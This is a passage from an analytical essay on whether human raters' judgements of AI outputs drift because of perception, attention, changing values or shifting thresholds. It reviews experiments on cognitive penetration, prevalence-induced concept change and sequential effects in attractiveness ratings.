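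Baker and Levin later found that about 75% of people could identify the race of the blurred faces when forced to choose. Firestone, in his *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, answers that the effect only has to hold for people who do not notice the difference. His answer seems right, but it leaves open whether race adds anything to the effect of the shading when the faces are clear.

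### The El Greco fallacy

Astigmatism cannot explain El Greco's unusually elongated figures, although some people once supposed it did. If it had made the world look stretched to him, his canvas would have looked stretched too, so he would have had to paint figures with normal proportions to match what he saw.

Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a study by Banerjee and colleagues, in which people recalled something ethical or unethical they had done and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Those who recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study with patches of grey in place of the numbers. If guilt made the world look darker, it should have darkened the patches too, and both groups should have chosen the same patch. People who recalled an unethical act still chose a darker one, so a general darkening of what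 they saw cannot explain their answers.

The test works only if the supposed distortion affects the item and the measuring device equally. In another experiment, people who held a wide rod across their bodies gave narrower estimates of a doorway-like gap. Firestone and Scholl had participants match the gap with a second gap instead of a measuring tape, and the effect remained. Hackel and colleagues objected that people only meant to pass through the first gap, so the rod might have made only that one look narrower. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked participants to imagine walking through both.

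The same logic applies outside vision. Hypnotised people asked to say when two minutes have passed may wait four. When Martin and colleagues asked people to compare two intervals, hypnosis affected their estimate of the first even when they were hypnotised during both. If hypnosis had simply changed how fast time seemed to pass, it would have affected both intervals equally and the effect should have cancelled out.

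Asking raters to match a reply against reference replies could rule out some explanations of drift but could not confirm a perceptual one. If a rater picks a more severe match for the household-chemicals reply in the fourth hour than in the first, a uniform change in how replies seem to her cannot explain it. If she picks the same match, all the replies, including the references, may seem worse to her, or they may seem the same and only her threshold for "harmful" may have moved. The matching task does not use that threshold, so she would pick the same match in either case.

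### Do moral words stand out?

Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel's 2014 research on "moral pop-out" is especially relevant because it involves both values and written words. They flashed strings of letters for 40 to 60 milliseconds and asked people whether each was a word. People identified moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than other words such as "limited". Gantman and Van Bavel took this as evidence that people become aware of moral content more easily. Follow-up studies linked the effect to a desire for justice.

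Firestone and Scholl think the effect comes from memory. The moral words, such as "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, whereas the other words, such as "steel" and "house", had little in common. People recognise "nurse" more quickly after "doctor" than after "butter" because "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to retrieve from memory, even if the letters look no clearer. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and then with words about transport. Both categories produced a pop-out effect, although neither has any obvious moral importance.

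These results show that relatedness alone can produce a pop-out effect, but not that it explains all of the moral one. Gantman and Van Bavel reported in 2016 that exposure to justice reduces the moral effect. Relatedness alone would not predict this, because the words are as closely related as before. But a motive can also act through memory. Firestone and Scholl suggest that hungry people may recognise food words more accurately because they are already thinking about food. Someone whose desire for justice has been satisfied may likewise think less about crime. Comparing moral and non-moral words that are equally related would show whether morality adds anything, but not whether any addition came from perception or memory.

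After three hours of looking for harm, a rater might similarly spot words like "toxic" and "fumes" sooner because they come to mind more readily. This could matter if she is skimming, but it probably matters less if she is reading carefully, since she then has far longer than 60 milliseconds for each word.

### Objections from speech and the brain

*Perception, as you make it* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2016), one of 34 commentaries published with Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception*, discusses artificially simplified recordings called sine-wave speech. These recordings provide some of the evidence that is hardest for Firestone and Scholl to explain. Most people hear strange squeaks until someone tells them that they are listening to speech, and sometimes also tells them the words. They then hear a voice, and cannot fully return to hearing squeaks.

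Information clearly changes what these listeners hear, though it may do so by directing their attention to certain features of the sound or by giving them a remembered sentence to match. The change doesn't seem to depend on what they want, because they can't undo it at will. Similarly, a rater who learns that a friendly reply follows a common fraud script may be unable to read it as innocent again. But that would be an effect of new information, and a rater's values can change without any.

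Other commentators pointed to the many nerve pathways that run from higher areas of the brain back to the visual areas. Firestone and Scholl (2017), in *Seeing and thinking*, reply that these pathways are compatible with any result. Even with the pathways in place, a printed pattern can seem to move when the viewer knows it is still. Firestone and Scholl also draw on a commentary by Gur, who argues that the returning signals are too coarse to alter fine detail because they pass through areas where each cell covers at least five degrees of the visual field, about the width of a palm at arm's length. Gur's argument could apply to the letters of a reply, which are much smaller, but it has little bearing on the impression a whole paragraph makes.

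### How attention differs from penetration

Firestone and Scholl accept that attention changes what people see, but compare a shift of attention to moving one's eyes or turning off the lights. Turning off the lights has the same effect on vision whether it is done on purpose or by accident. Paul Churchland argued in 1988 that people control perception by changing their assumptions, because they can switch at will between two views of an ambiguous drawing such as the Necker cube. Later experiments found that the switches depend on which corner of the cube the viewer attends to. *Attention and memory-driven effects in action studies* (Tseng, Lane and Bridgeman, 2016) describes a similar case from the authors' own research, which tested whether people detect changes on a screen better when their hands are near it. Correct answers shifted towards the right-hand side, which suggests that the hands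 affected where people attended.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as cognitive penetration. Block includes attention to a particular feature, such as a colour. Firestone and Scholl exclude simple changes in which place, object or feature a person focuses on, though they allow that attention may shape perception in richer ways.

A rater's values more plausibly change how a reply appears to her by shifting her attention than by affecting her perception directly. Someone reading a 500-word reply can choose where to look. If a rater has come to care more about risk, she may slow down at a sentence about poisonous fumes that she would have skimmed in the first hour. She then bases her choice on different information, even if each sentence would have read the same to her before. A researcher could test this by pointing out the sentence to a rater whose values have not changed. If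 the reply then seems as dangerous to that rater as it does to the first, attention may be the whole explanation.

A rater who comes to care more about danger could also both give it more weight, which raises w, and notice more of it, which raises g. If w and g each rise by half, danger counts 2.25 times as much in her choices as before. A developer who attributed the whole increase to w would overestimate how much her values had changed.

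### Is adaptation a mark of perception?

Firestone and Scholl allow that earlier items can change how people perceive later ones. The visual system can become more sensitive to features it has often processed. Because no belief or desire causes this change, they do not call it cognitive penetration. A perceptual system could therefore adapt to hours of mild replies even if it is encapsulated from beliefs and desires.

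Block treats adaptation as one of the most useful signs that a process is perceptual. After a person has watched a waterfall, still objects seem to drift upwards. After a person stares at a suitably coloured picture for 30 seconds, a colourless version briefly appears coloured, with blue where the first picture had yellow. The effect shifts perception away from the earlier stimulus and then fades within seconds, faster than a change of opinion would normally reverse.

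Block treats adaptation as a sign of perception, not as its definition. He acknowledges a circularity, because researchers need other signs of perception to establish that adaptation is perceptual. He answers that several signs tend to agree. One is rivalry, in which a person shown a different image in each eye experiences the images in alternation.

The argument is weaker if adaptation just means that judgements shift away from earlier items, because criterion-setting theory predicts the same pattern from a moving threshold. Thought may also adapt in a similar way, since a word can temporarily seem to lose its meaning after many repetitions. More convincing cases of adaptation have features that a moving threshold cannot easily explain. Rolfs and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had watched many collisions between discs were less likely to see an ambiguous event as a collision,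 but only if it fell on the same part of the retina as the earlier collisions. If they had merely become stricter about what counts as a collision, they should have been stricter wherever the event appeared. There is no equivalent test for how menacing a reply seems, because menace has no particular location on the retina.

### What a reader perceives

Research on speech suggests that people adapt to some aspects of language but not others. Block describes experiments by Arthur Samuel in which people who had heard a series of words containing a "d" sound became more likely to hear an ambiguous sound as "b". The effect was weaker but still present when noise replaced the "d" and listeners filled it in themselves. But "gift" had no greater effect than the invented word "giss", which suggests that listeners adapted to the sounds but not to the words. Hanif and colleagues, by contrast, found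 a robust adaptation effect for written words. Block thinks this may not be surprising, because one area of the brain responds to the visual form of words.

Seeing the form of a word is still very different from finding a paragraph menacing. To find the household-chemicals reply dangerous, a rater has to understand it, know something about chemicals and guess who might be asking. By Firestone and Scholl's standard, she judges that a reply is harmful much as she judges that a shoe is expensive. If only what people see in this strict sense counts as perception, almost any change in how raters label text for harmfulness is by definition a change in judgement.

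In a looser sense of perception, a reader can perceive a sentence as curt or threatening before weighing anything. Fodor included language among the mind's encapsulated systems, although he thought that those systems produced fairly basic information and that opinions about danger came from thought. The line between perceiving and judging is also less clear outside vision. When a shoe hurts, it isn't obvious whether the wearer perceives that it is uncomfortable or infers it from the pain.

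An impression of a text resembles perception if it forms quickly and without effort, and persists even when the reader knows it is wrong. A rater may know that a reply contains standard safety advice and still find it menacing. Prejudices can also be quick and stubborn, so these features don't prove that an impression is perceptual. But they let us distinguish how a reply comes across from what the rater decides about it, and perceptual adaptation to text has to mean a change in how the reply comes across. For voices and images, the strict sense is often enough, since a voice can sound harsher or a picture can look darker.

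### What each view implies for drift

If perception is encapsulated, a change in a rater's values cannot directly alter how a reply comes across to her. Each part of her drift must then be either a change in how replies appear to her or a change in how she judges them, though both can happen at once. In the signal detection example, the borderline reply's mean was 0.5 below the rater's threshold, and she flagged it 31% of the time. Suppose exposure to mild replies raises the mean by 0.25 and a new conviction about safety lowers the threshold by 0.25. She now flags the reply 50% of the time, and each cause accounts for half of the change.

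If perception is penetrable, the conviction could have caused both changes. Researchers might correctly measure that replies had come to seem worse to the rater and still be wrong to attribute this to adaptation, because a changed value might be the reason. They would also have to establish what caused the change in appearance. If exposure caused it, a few hours of more varied replies might reverse it, whereas a change caused by her conviction should last as long as she holds it.

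The experiments so far give little reason to think that values directly change how a text reads. Moral pop-out is the closest case, and memory could explain it. The possibility still matters because a rater's values count as changed only if she endorses her new weighting on reflection. To decide whether she does, she would probably reread some of the replies she had flagged. If her new values made those replies read as more dangerous, she would be relying on impressions that those values had produced, much as Jill relies on Jack's face.

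## Experiments that change how common a category is

If earlier replies can shift a rater's answers, the number of bad ones should matter. Psychologists have tested this by making one category of items rare part-way through a task. People often widen the category to include borderline items they used to leave out, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. A rater who now rarely sees a dangerous reply might start to flag replies she would have let pass earlier. None of these experiments involved raters of AI outputs, although one used a commercial labelling app.

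### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven studies with Harvard students. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots for half a second each and pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For a control group, this mix never changed. For the other students, the share of blue dots fell to 40% after the first 200 dots, then to 28%, 16% and finally 6%, where it stayed for the last 650.

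The researchers then plotted how often the students answered "blue" at each point on the colour range, a curve known as a psychometric function. In the control group, the curves for the first and last 200 dots were almost identical. In the other group, the students called more of the intermediate dots blue at the end than at the start. Both groups judged the same number of dots, so tiredness or practice alone cannot explain the difference.

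The other six studies varied the design.

| Items | Students analysed | Change in prevalence | Answers to borderline items late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dots | 21 | Blue falls from 50% to 6% | "Blue" more often |
| 1,000 dots, with a warning | 39 | Same fall | "Blue" more often |
| 800 dots, with instructions or payment for some | 91 | Same fall | "Blue" more often |
| 800 dots | 37 | Same fall, gradual or sudden | "Blue" more often |
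| 1,000 dots | 22 | Blue rises from 6% to 50% | "Blue" less often |
| 800 faces | 48 | Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% | "Threat" more often |
| 240 research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% | "Reject" more often |

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) replicated Levari and colleagues' experiment with 60 younger and 60 older adults, again with a control group for each age. Unlike the original, it gives percentages for individual items. For a dot a third of the way from purple to blue, the proportion of younger adults who called it blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200 when blue dots became rare. Among older adults it rose from 30% to 58%.

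The students in the second study were warned that blue dots would become less common, and still called more of the intermediate dots blue. In the line-length experiment by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, by contrast, people who expected more long lines answered "long" more often. Knowing the mix in advance therefore does not always push answers towards the common category.

In the third study, some students were told to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and others were also told that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. The statistical model's coefficient for the difference from the control group was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction, and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize. These coefficients are hard to translate into percentages, but they suggest that the instruction alone didn't help and that the prize helped somewhat. A small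 chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so the study doesn't rule out that people could resist the effect if they had more at stake.

The result still makes a deliberate change of mind less likely. A student who had decided to use "blue" more loosely could have gone back to the old usage when asked to be consistent. The students probably didn't notice that their answers had changed, or couldn't tell by how much. If the same is true of raters, guidelines that only ask them to be consistent will not stop this kind of drift.

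### What the written proposals add

Sensory adaptation could plausibly explain the dot results. After hundreds of purple dots, an intermediate one might really look bluer, much as a colourless picture briefly looks blue to someone who has been staring at yellow. Faces can produce visual aftereffects too. The results for the research proposals are much harder to explain this way.

The students in that study played members of an ethics board and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry out each proposed experiment. The proposals averaged about 25 words and stayed on the screen until the student answered. Levari and colleagues had paid about 360 people online to rate a larger set of proposals on a seven-point scale, and used the ratings to choose 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical ones. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers give participants a plant that causes itching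 and tell them it is a natural remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Devine and colleagues found the same effect in younger adults. For one level of ethicality, the share who would not allow the study rose from 33% in the first 48 trials to 50% in the last 48, although the researchers describe such examples as anecdotal. This rise is close to the imaginary rater's, from 30% to 50%, and came from moral judgements of short texts.

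Unethical proposals don't differ from ethical ones in colour or shape, so the students' visual systems had nothing relevant to adapt to. The most natural explanation is a criterion shift, in which an ambiguous proposal seems as bad as before but students now consider it bad enough to reject. Students might also have given more weight to deception and less to scientific value. But the experiment doesn't rule out perceptual adaptation in a looser sense, in which a proposal seems more disturbing after a series of harmless ones. Levari and colleagues write that purple dots "began to look blue" and that ambiguous proposals "began to seem unethical", but they recorded only which key the students pressed.

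Alternatively, the dots and the proposals may involve different processes that happen to shift answers in the same direction. A single explanation for all seven studies would be simpler, but the results don't require one.

The effect may be weaker when people take longer over each item. Robert Wilson, who reanalysed the data from the original studies, noted that the effects were smallest for the proposals, which were about five seconds apart, whereas the dots were less than one second apart. Older adults in the replication took 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal than younger adults, and showed no significant effect on the proposals (p = .13). Devine and colleagues suggest that the influence of earlier items may fade with time, or that slower people may be trying harder to be accurate. If either is right, the effect may also be weaker in preference labelling, where a rater may spend minutes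 on two long replies.

### When people learn whether they were right

Earlier research had found the opposite effect. In a simulated airport baggage check from 2007, people missed a much higher proportion of weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. They had become more reluctant to call anything a weapon. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback can explain the contradiction.

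Their first experiment, with data from 51 people online, used purple and blue dots again. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without feedback. In both runs, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. People then called more dots blue without feedback, as in the original studies, but fewer dots blue with it. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either run, while the criterion (c) moved in opposite directions in the two runs.

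A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy. Feedback again made people more conservative. Without feedback, people became more liberal if it was their first run, but those who had already done the run with feedback kept the stricter standard they had just learned. In each group's first run, people also became slightly worse at telling the shapes apart, with d′ falling by about 0.25.

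Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback keep track of their own answers. Someone who notices that she rarely presses "blue" any more may suspect that she has become too strict and start pressing it more often. With feedback, she also learns that most of her mistakes are purple dots she called blue, because most dots are now purple, so she becomes more cautious about pressing "blue".

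This experiment is evidence that people changed how they decided, because both runs contained the same mix of dots. If a long series of purple dots had made the intermediate ones look bluer, people should have called more of them blue in both runs. Feedback must have changed their decisions, unless it somehow changed how the dots looked.

But the shift without feedback could still have been perceptual. If the rarity of blue dots made intermediate dots look bluer by the same 0.3 standard deviations in both runs, and feedback led people to raise their threshold by 0.6, they would be more liberal by 0.3 without feedback and more conservative by 0.3 with it. Gao and colleagues' participants seem to have corrected for a persistent illusion in a similar way. The stable d′ doesn't rule out a perceptual shift, because a uniform change in appearance would leave it unchanged.

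The experiment in *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) is the closest of these to commercial data labelling. It used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 803 participants, many of them medical students, judged blocks of 80 skin images, in which either 50% or 20% showed melanoma and the rest showed harmless moles. With feedback, people were more conservative when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, they were slightly more liberal (c fell from 0.34 to 0.31), but the difference could easily be chance (p = .47).

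Wolfe also found that blocks with feedback affected the next block, even when it came a day or more later, but blocks without feedback had no clear effect. This is weak evidence that drift without feedback fades, because there was hardly any drift to carry over. The share of melanomas was also constant within each block, and at 20%, melanomas were still much more common than blue dots were at the end of the original studies.

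*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. People became more conservative when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′, and the shift was larger when they received feedback after every trial. The paper also describes experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback removed the conservative shift but did not reliably produce a liberal one.

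*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found signs of a liberal shift in visual search. Without feedback, 98 people looking for a letter T among Ls gave more false alarms when the T was present in 20% of displays than when it was present in 80%. Overall, though, the effect looks less dependable in applied tasks than with coloured dots.

People who compare AI outputs usually have no correct answer to learn from, so their situation is more like the runs without feedback. As harmful replies become rarer, they might flag harm more readily or not change at all. But if a company regularly tells its raters which flags were wrong, the same decline could make them more reluctant to flag anything.

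### Rival explanations

Wilson proposed in 2018 that the effect doesn't require any special response to rarity. In this model, each answer depends on the current item, on earlier items and on earlier answers. Adapted to harmfulness labels, it is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_f f + \beta_F F + \beta_C C)}}$$

Here f is the current item, F is a running total of earlier items and C is a running total of earlier answers. In both totals, older entries count for less. β₀ is a general tendency to answer "harmful", and the other β terms are weights. A negative weight on F moves the answer away from earlier items, and a positive weight on C moves it towards earlier answers.

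Suppose half of the earlier replies were harmful, half of a rater's earlier answers were "harmful", and she flags a borderline reply 30% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat F as the average of the earlier replies and C as the average of her earlier answers, scoring harmful as 1 and harmless as −1, so that both start at 0. Harmful replies then fall to 6% of the total and her "harmful" answers to 15%, so F becomes −0.88 and C becomes −0.70. With weights of −1.6 on F and 0.8 on C, the earlier replies add 1.41 to the sum in the exponent and her earlier answers subtract 0.56. She now flags the borderline reply 50% of the time.

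If her own earlier answers had twice the influence, she would flag it only 36% of the time. When Devine and colleagues fitted the model to their data on dots, they found that older adults' answers depended more on their own previous answers, which may partly explain why they changed less. They found no notable age difference when they fitted the model to the data on proposals, even though older adults were less affected there too.

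Wilson could use people's behaviour while the mix was constant to predict how much they would shift when it changed. This suggests that drift over a session can build up from small influences from one item to the next. If those influences fade within a few items, a rater's standard should recover soon after the mix returns to normal. But the model doesn't show whether earlier items make the current reply seem worse by contrast or move the rater's threshold.

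Levari (2022) offered a different explanation in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. In range-frequency terms, an intermediate dot seems bluer because it rises in rank as blue dots become rare. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested this by widening the range of the rare category as its members became scarcer, so that borderline items kept the same relative position. The effect shrank or disappeared.

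This result is harder to explain if people only monitor their own answers. Making the blue dots more extreme doesn't make them more numerous, so people would still notice that they rarely pressed "blue". Wilson's model predicts a smaller shift, but possibly not one small enough to match the result. In the example above, making the rare harmful replies three times as extreme lowers the final rate only from 50% to 45%.

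If the range of outputs matters, the effect on raters depends on which bad outputs a developer removes. Raters should become stricter about borderline replies if the developer removes the most dangerous outputs first, and less so if a few of those remain.

These explanations all concern how people assign items to a category. In Mühlbauer's 2025 experiment, people instead judged similarity and did not have to call anything blue. The experiment used triplet embedding, in which people judge the similarity of items in sets of three. An algorithm then places all the items on a map so that the distances between them fit those judgements. These distances changed with the mix of colours.

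These judgements were comparisons, like those in preference labelling. In the comparison model, adaptation can stretch or shrink the apparent difference between two outputs, and the changed distances on the map are consistent with that. A different mix of outputs could therefore affect preferences even when raters never use a label such as "harmful". The abstract doesn't report which distances grew, so the direction of any such effect is unknown.

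### How general the effect is

Albrecht and Spektor question whether prevalence-induced concept change is a general feature of human categorisation. They trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that keeps a record of earlier inputs, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into low and high, and made high numbers rare halfway through training. If simple learning from a sequence were enough to produce the effect, the network should have widened its "high" category.

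The network did the opposite of what people do. When most of the numbers in a test were low, it classified nearly all the low ones correctly but only 61% of the high ones. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that people probably need something more than this kind of learning to show the effect, such as prior knowledge or some form of internal feedback.

The simulation does not closely match people who receive no feedback, because training gave the network the correct label for every number and rewarded accuracy. Lyu and colleagues found that people who receive correct answers also shift towards the common category. Albrecht and Spektor point out that they tested the network without feedback, but some people in the shapes experiment also kept their stricter standard after feedback ended.

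Prior training does not always keep people's category boundaries from shifting, though. Albrecht and Spektor cite research by Plate and colleagues in which adults and children first learned to distinguish emotions with feedback. Their boundaries still shifted dramatically when the feedback stopped and the mix of emotions changed. Initial training with correct answers might therefore protect raters against drift in some tasks but not in others.

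Albrecht and Spektor also cite two studies of body size to argue that the effect appears when women judge female bodies but not when men judge male ones. But according to its title, the study on men did find the effect for muscular bodies, though not for thin ones. This fits a narrower version of their argument, in which social expectations influence which qualities are affected. By analogy, a rater's standard might drift for harmfulness but not for grammar.

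They add that nobody has systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rarer. This is surprising, since the studies of threatening faces and unethical proposals both seem to involve undesirable categories. Those two studies are also the most relevant to harmful AI outputs.

### A rater for whom bad outputs become rare

Suppose a rater's first batch contains 30% harmful replies, 20% borderline ones and 50% acceptable ones. She flags 95% of the harmful replies, 30% of the borderline ones and 2% of the acceptable ones, or about 36% of the batch. In a later batch from a better model, only 5% of the replies are harmful, 20% are borderline and 75% are acceptable. If she kept the same standard, she would flag about 12%. If she now flags half of the borderline replies, the total is about 16%, and the developer will underestimate how much the model has improved.

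The experiments make this a realistic possibility, particularly for a rater who receives no feedback, but they do not give a good estimate of its size. The largest shifts occurred with coloured dots shown for half a second. The effect was smaller for short texts and close to zero for skin images on the labelling app.

It is also unclear how the effect carries over to pairs. In all of these experiments except Mühlbauer's similarity task, participants gave a yes-or-no answer about one item or display at a time. A rater who compares a borderline reply with a refusal can judge one against the other, which might weaken the influence of replies she read earlier. But if pairs with one very bad output become rare, she may start to treat small differences between good outputs as important. She would then choose the slightly better output more consistently, and a shifted threshold for "harmful" would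 not explain that change.

The sessions were also much shorter than a working day, since judging 240 proposals at about five seconds each takes 20 minutes. The students did not judge more proposals the next day, so nobody knows whether their stricter standard would have lasted overnight. Levari and colleagues also did not show them their early and late decisions side by side and ask which they stood by. Some students may have come to believe that deceiving participants about an itchy plant is wrong, but others might have been embarrassed to learn that they had approved a similar study ten minutes earlier.

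## Experiments that separate the previous item from the previous answer

A rater who has just read instructions for making a poison has probably flagged them as harmful. If she then passes a reply about household chemicals, it may have seemed mild next to the poison, or she may have been reluctant to press "harmful" twice in a row. Her labels fit both explanations because her previous answer usually depends on the previous item. Researchers have found several ways to separate the effects of the two, mostly in experiments where people rate the attractiveness of faces. The participants did not rate AI outputs, but attractiveness, like the quality of a reply, has no correct answer.

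### Asking about hair between faces

Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015) changed the question from one face to the next in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*. One group first rated female faces for both attractiveness and hair darkness, two traits that a preliminary experiment had found to be unrelated. Their average ratings gave each face a baseline value. A second group then rated the first face for attractiveness, the second for hair darkness, and so on. On a hair trial, an attractive face with fair hair got a low number and an unattractive face with dark hair got a high one, so the previous answer no longer showed how attractive the previous face was.

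The previous answer and the previous face had opposite effects. People rated a face as more attractive if they had just given a high number for hair darkness, which is assimilation to the previous answer. They rated it as less attractive if the previous face was attractive, which is contrast with the previous item. The contrast grew when the previous face had stayed on the screen longer, according to Penn Today's *Penn study sees changing faces of beauty* (2015), an article from the researchers' university. Assimilation did not grow with viewing time. Aftereffects of simple visual features also grow with exposure, so the researchers concluded that people actually saw the second face differently.

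That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A longer look also gives people more time to form an opinion of a face, and a firmer opinion could produce a stronger contrast in judgement without any change in perception. People also later recognised the faces from the hair trials no better than chance, which is odd because it suggests they had paid those faces little attention.

In another experiment, people alternated between rating the temperature of places and the attractiveness of faces, and neither effect appeared. Pegors and colleagues thought the two kinds of item were too different to influence each other. If so, both effects might be weaker for a rater who moves from a poem to a piece of code than for one who reads twenty medical answers in a row.

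### Two effects that nearly cancel

Most researchers let people answer the same question throughout and separate the two influences statistically. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, used a regression model that goes back to work by Jesteadt, Luce and Green in 1977:

$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_t + \beta_2 R_{t-1} + \beta_3 S_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

R is the person's rating, S is the baseline value of the face, t is the current face and t − 1 is the previous one. β₂ measures the influence of the previous answer and β₃ that of the previous face. Twenty-five students saw 80 male faces twice, each for three seconds, and rated them from 1 to 8. On average, β₂ was 0.213, which means ratings moved towards the previous answer (assimilation), and β₃ was −0.226, which means they moved away from the previous face's baseline value (contrast). Assimilation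 appeared in 24 of the 25 students and contrast in all 25.

These influences almost cancel. When a face was one point more attractive, students rated it about 1.09 points higher. Seeing that face should lower the next rating by 0.23, and giving it the higher rating should raise the next one by 1.09 × 0.213, or about 0.23. Someone who looked only at the order of the faces would find no effect, even if both influences were real.

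Kramer and Jones (2020), in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, doubt that the contrast is real. They ran five experiments with 100 female faces and a scale from 0 to 9. In the first, the coefficients were 0.23 for the previous rating and −0.14 for the previous face. But the two predictors were strongly correlated (0.59 on average), which can make their separate coefficients misleading. When they left out the previous rating, the coefficient for the previous face changed to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed Huang and colleagues' data, and called the combined results "uninterpretable".

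This goes too far, because the contrast should disappear in the simpler model even if it is real. A more attractive face also receives a higher rating (0.87 points for every point of baseline value), which raises the next rating. Adding this indirect effect to the direct contrast effect gives −0.14 + 0.87 × 0.23 = 0.06, close to the 0.03 that Kramer and Jones found. Their simpler model measures the combined effect of the last face and the last answer, so it cannot show that either has no effect of its own.

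Rater drift is another reason to distrust the regression. Suppose a person goes through a spell of rating every face a point too high. If she has just given a 6 to a face with a baseline value of 5, she is probably still in that spell and will overrate the next face too. The gap between her last rating and that face's baseline value therefore helps predict her next rating. Because the gap is the rating minus the baseline value, the regression gives the previous rating a positive coefficient and the previous face's value a negative one of about the same size, even though neither influenced her. Huang and colleagues' averages of 0.213 and −0.226 fit this pattern, but they would also fit two real effects of similar strength.

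An analyst who applied this regression to a day's harmfulness scores could therefore mistake slow drift for an influence of each reply on the next. To check for this, the analyst can replace the previous rating with the next one in the regression. A future rating cannot influence the present one, so if it predicts the present rating as well as the previous one did, slow drift is the more likely explanation.

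### Removing the previous answer

A generous spell cannot explain the contrast in Pegors and colleagues' experiment, because the hair ratings were unrelated to how attractive the faces were. It also cannot explain the results of *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments* (Kramer and Pustelnik, 2021), which removed the first answer. In that study, 62 volunteers looked at one face for three seconds without rating it, and then rated a second. The rating of the second face fell by 0.14 points for every extra point of attractiveness in the first. This effect is the same size as the contrast that Kramer and Jones had suspected of being a statistical artefact, which makes it less likely that their contrast was one.

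Even this design does not show that the second face looked different. People form impressions of attractiveness automatically, so participants may have silently judged the first face and then compared the second with it. Kramer and Pustelnik acknowledge this and say researchers still need to find a way, if one exists, to separate the two explanations.

*Serial dependence in the perception of attractiveness* (Xia, Leib and Whitney, 2016) reports the opposite effect, in which faces seen up to six seconds earlier pulled ratings of the current face towards their own level of attractiveness. Vision researchers call this pull serial dependence, and suggest that it keeps perception stable while lighting and viewpoint change. Participants rated the same images twice in different random orders, so the researchers could use the previous image's rating from the other run instead of the answer the participant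 had just given. They conclude that the pull was perceptual.

Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, also found that ratings shifted toward the previous item when people had not rated that item. People looked at an artistic photograph without rating it and then said how much they liked a second. They liked the second more if other people had liked the first.

| Study | Items | Time on screen | Treatment of the previous answer | Effect of the previous item |
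|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegors and colleagues | Female faces | 4 seconds or more | Answer was about hair | Contrast |
| Xia and colleagues | Photographs of one celebrity per participant | 1 second | Values came from a separate run | Assimilation |
| Chang and colleagues | Artistic photographs | 3 seconds | No answer | Assimilation |
| Huang and colleagues | Male faces | 3 seconds | Statistical adjustment | Contrast |
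| Kramer and Jones, first experiment | Female faces | Until the person answered | Statistical adjustment | Contrast, but no effect without the adjustment |
| Kramer and Pustelnik | Female faces | 3 seconds | No answer | Contrast |

Exposure time is the explanation researchers mention most often. A brief glimpse may pull the next judgement towards it, whereas a longer look causes adaptation and pushes the next judgement away. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, found a pull after faces were shown for 56 milliseconds. The pull grew as exposure increased to 250 milliseconds, then stayed level up to one second. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but it requires the pull to become a push between one and three seconds, and Chang and colleagues still found a pull at three seconds. Kramer and Pustelnik suggest that this could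 be because people had to detect a dot while looking at the first photograph, or because the second photograph was always neutral.

The similarity between consecutive items could matter too. Each of Xia and colleagues' participants saw photographs of only one celebrity, while participants in most of the other studies saw a series of strangers. Averaging successive views of one person makes sense because a person's attractiveness changes little in six seconds, but there is less reason to average two different people. Alais and colleagues mixed men's and women's faces at random and found the pull only between consecutive faces of the same sex. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) describes a general pattern in which similar items produce assimilation and dissimilar ones can produce contrast. By analogy, two answers to nearly the same medical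 question might draw a rater's judgements together, whereas a poison recipe might make the answer about household chemicals seem milder.

Xia and colleagues' analysis may also have created or exaggerated a pull. Kramer and Jones object that it pooled ratings without accounting for which ones came from the same person. A generous participant gives high ratings in both runs, so her high rating of one image would go with her high rating of the next even if the first had no influence on the second. The objection does not apply in the same way to Chang and colleagues, who scored the first photograph using other people's ratings.

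### Removing the previous item

Kramer and Pustelnik's volunteers also did a task that removed the first face instead of the first answer. They followed an on-screen instruction to select a random number from 0 to 9, then rated a face. Selecting a number one point higher raised the rating by only 0.02 (p = .051), compared with 0.23 when the previous response was a freely chosen rating in Kramer and Jones's first experiment. A Bayesian comparison favoured no effect by about four to one.

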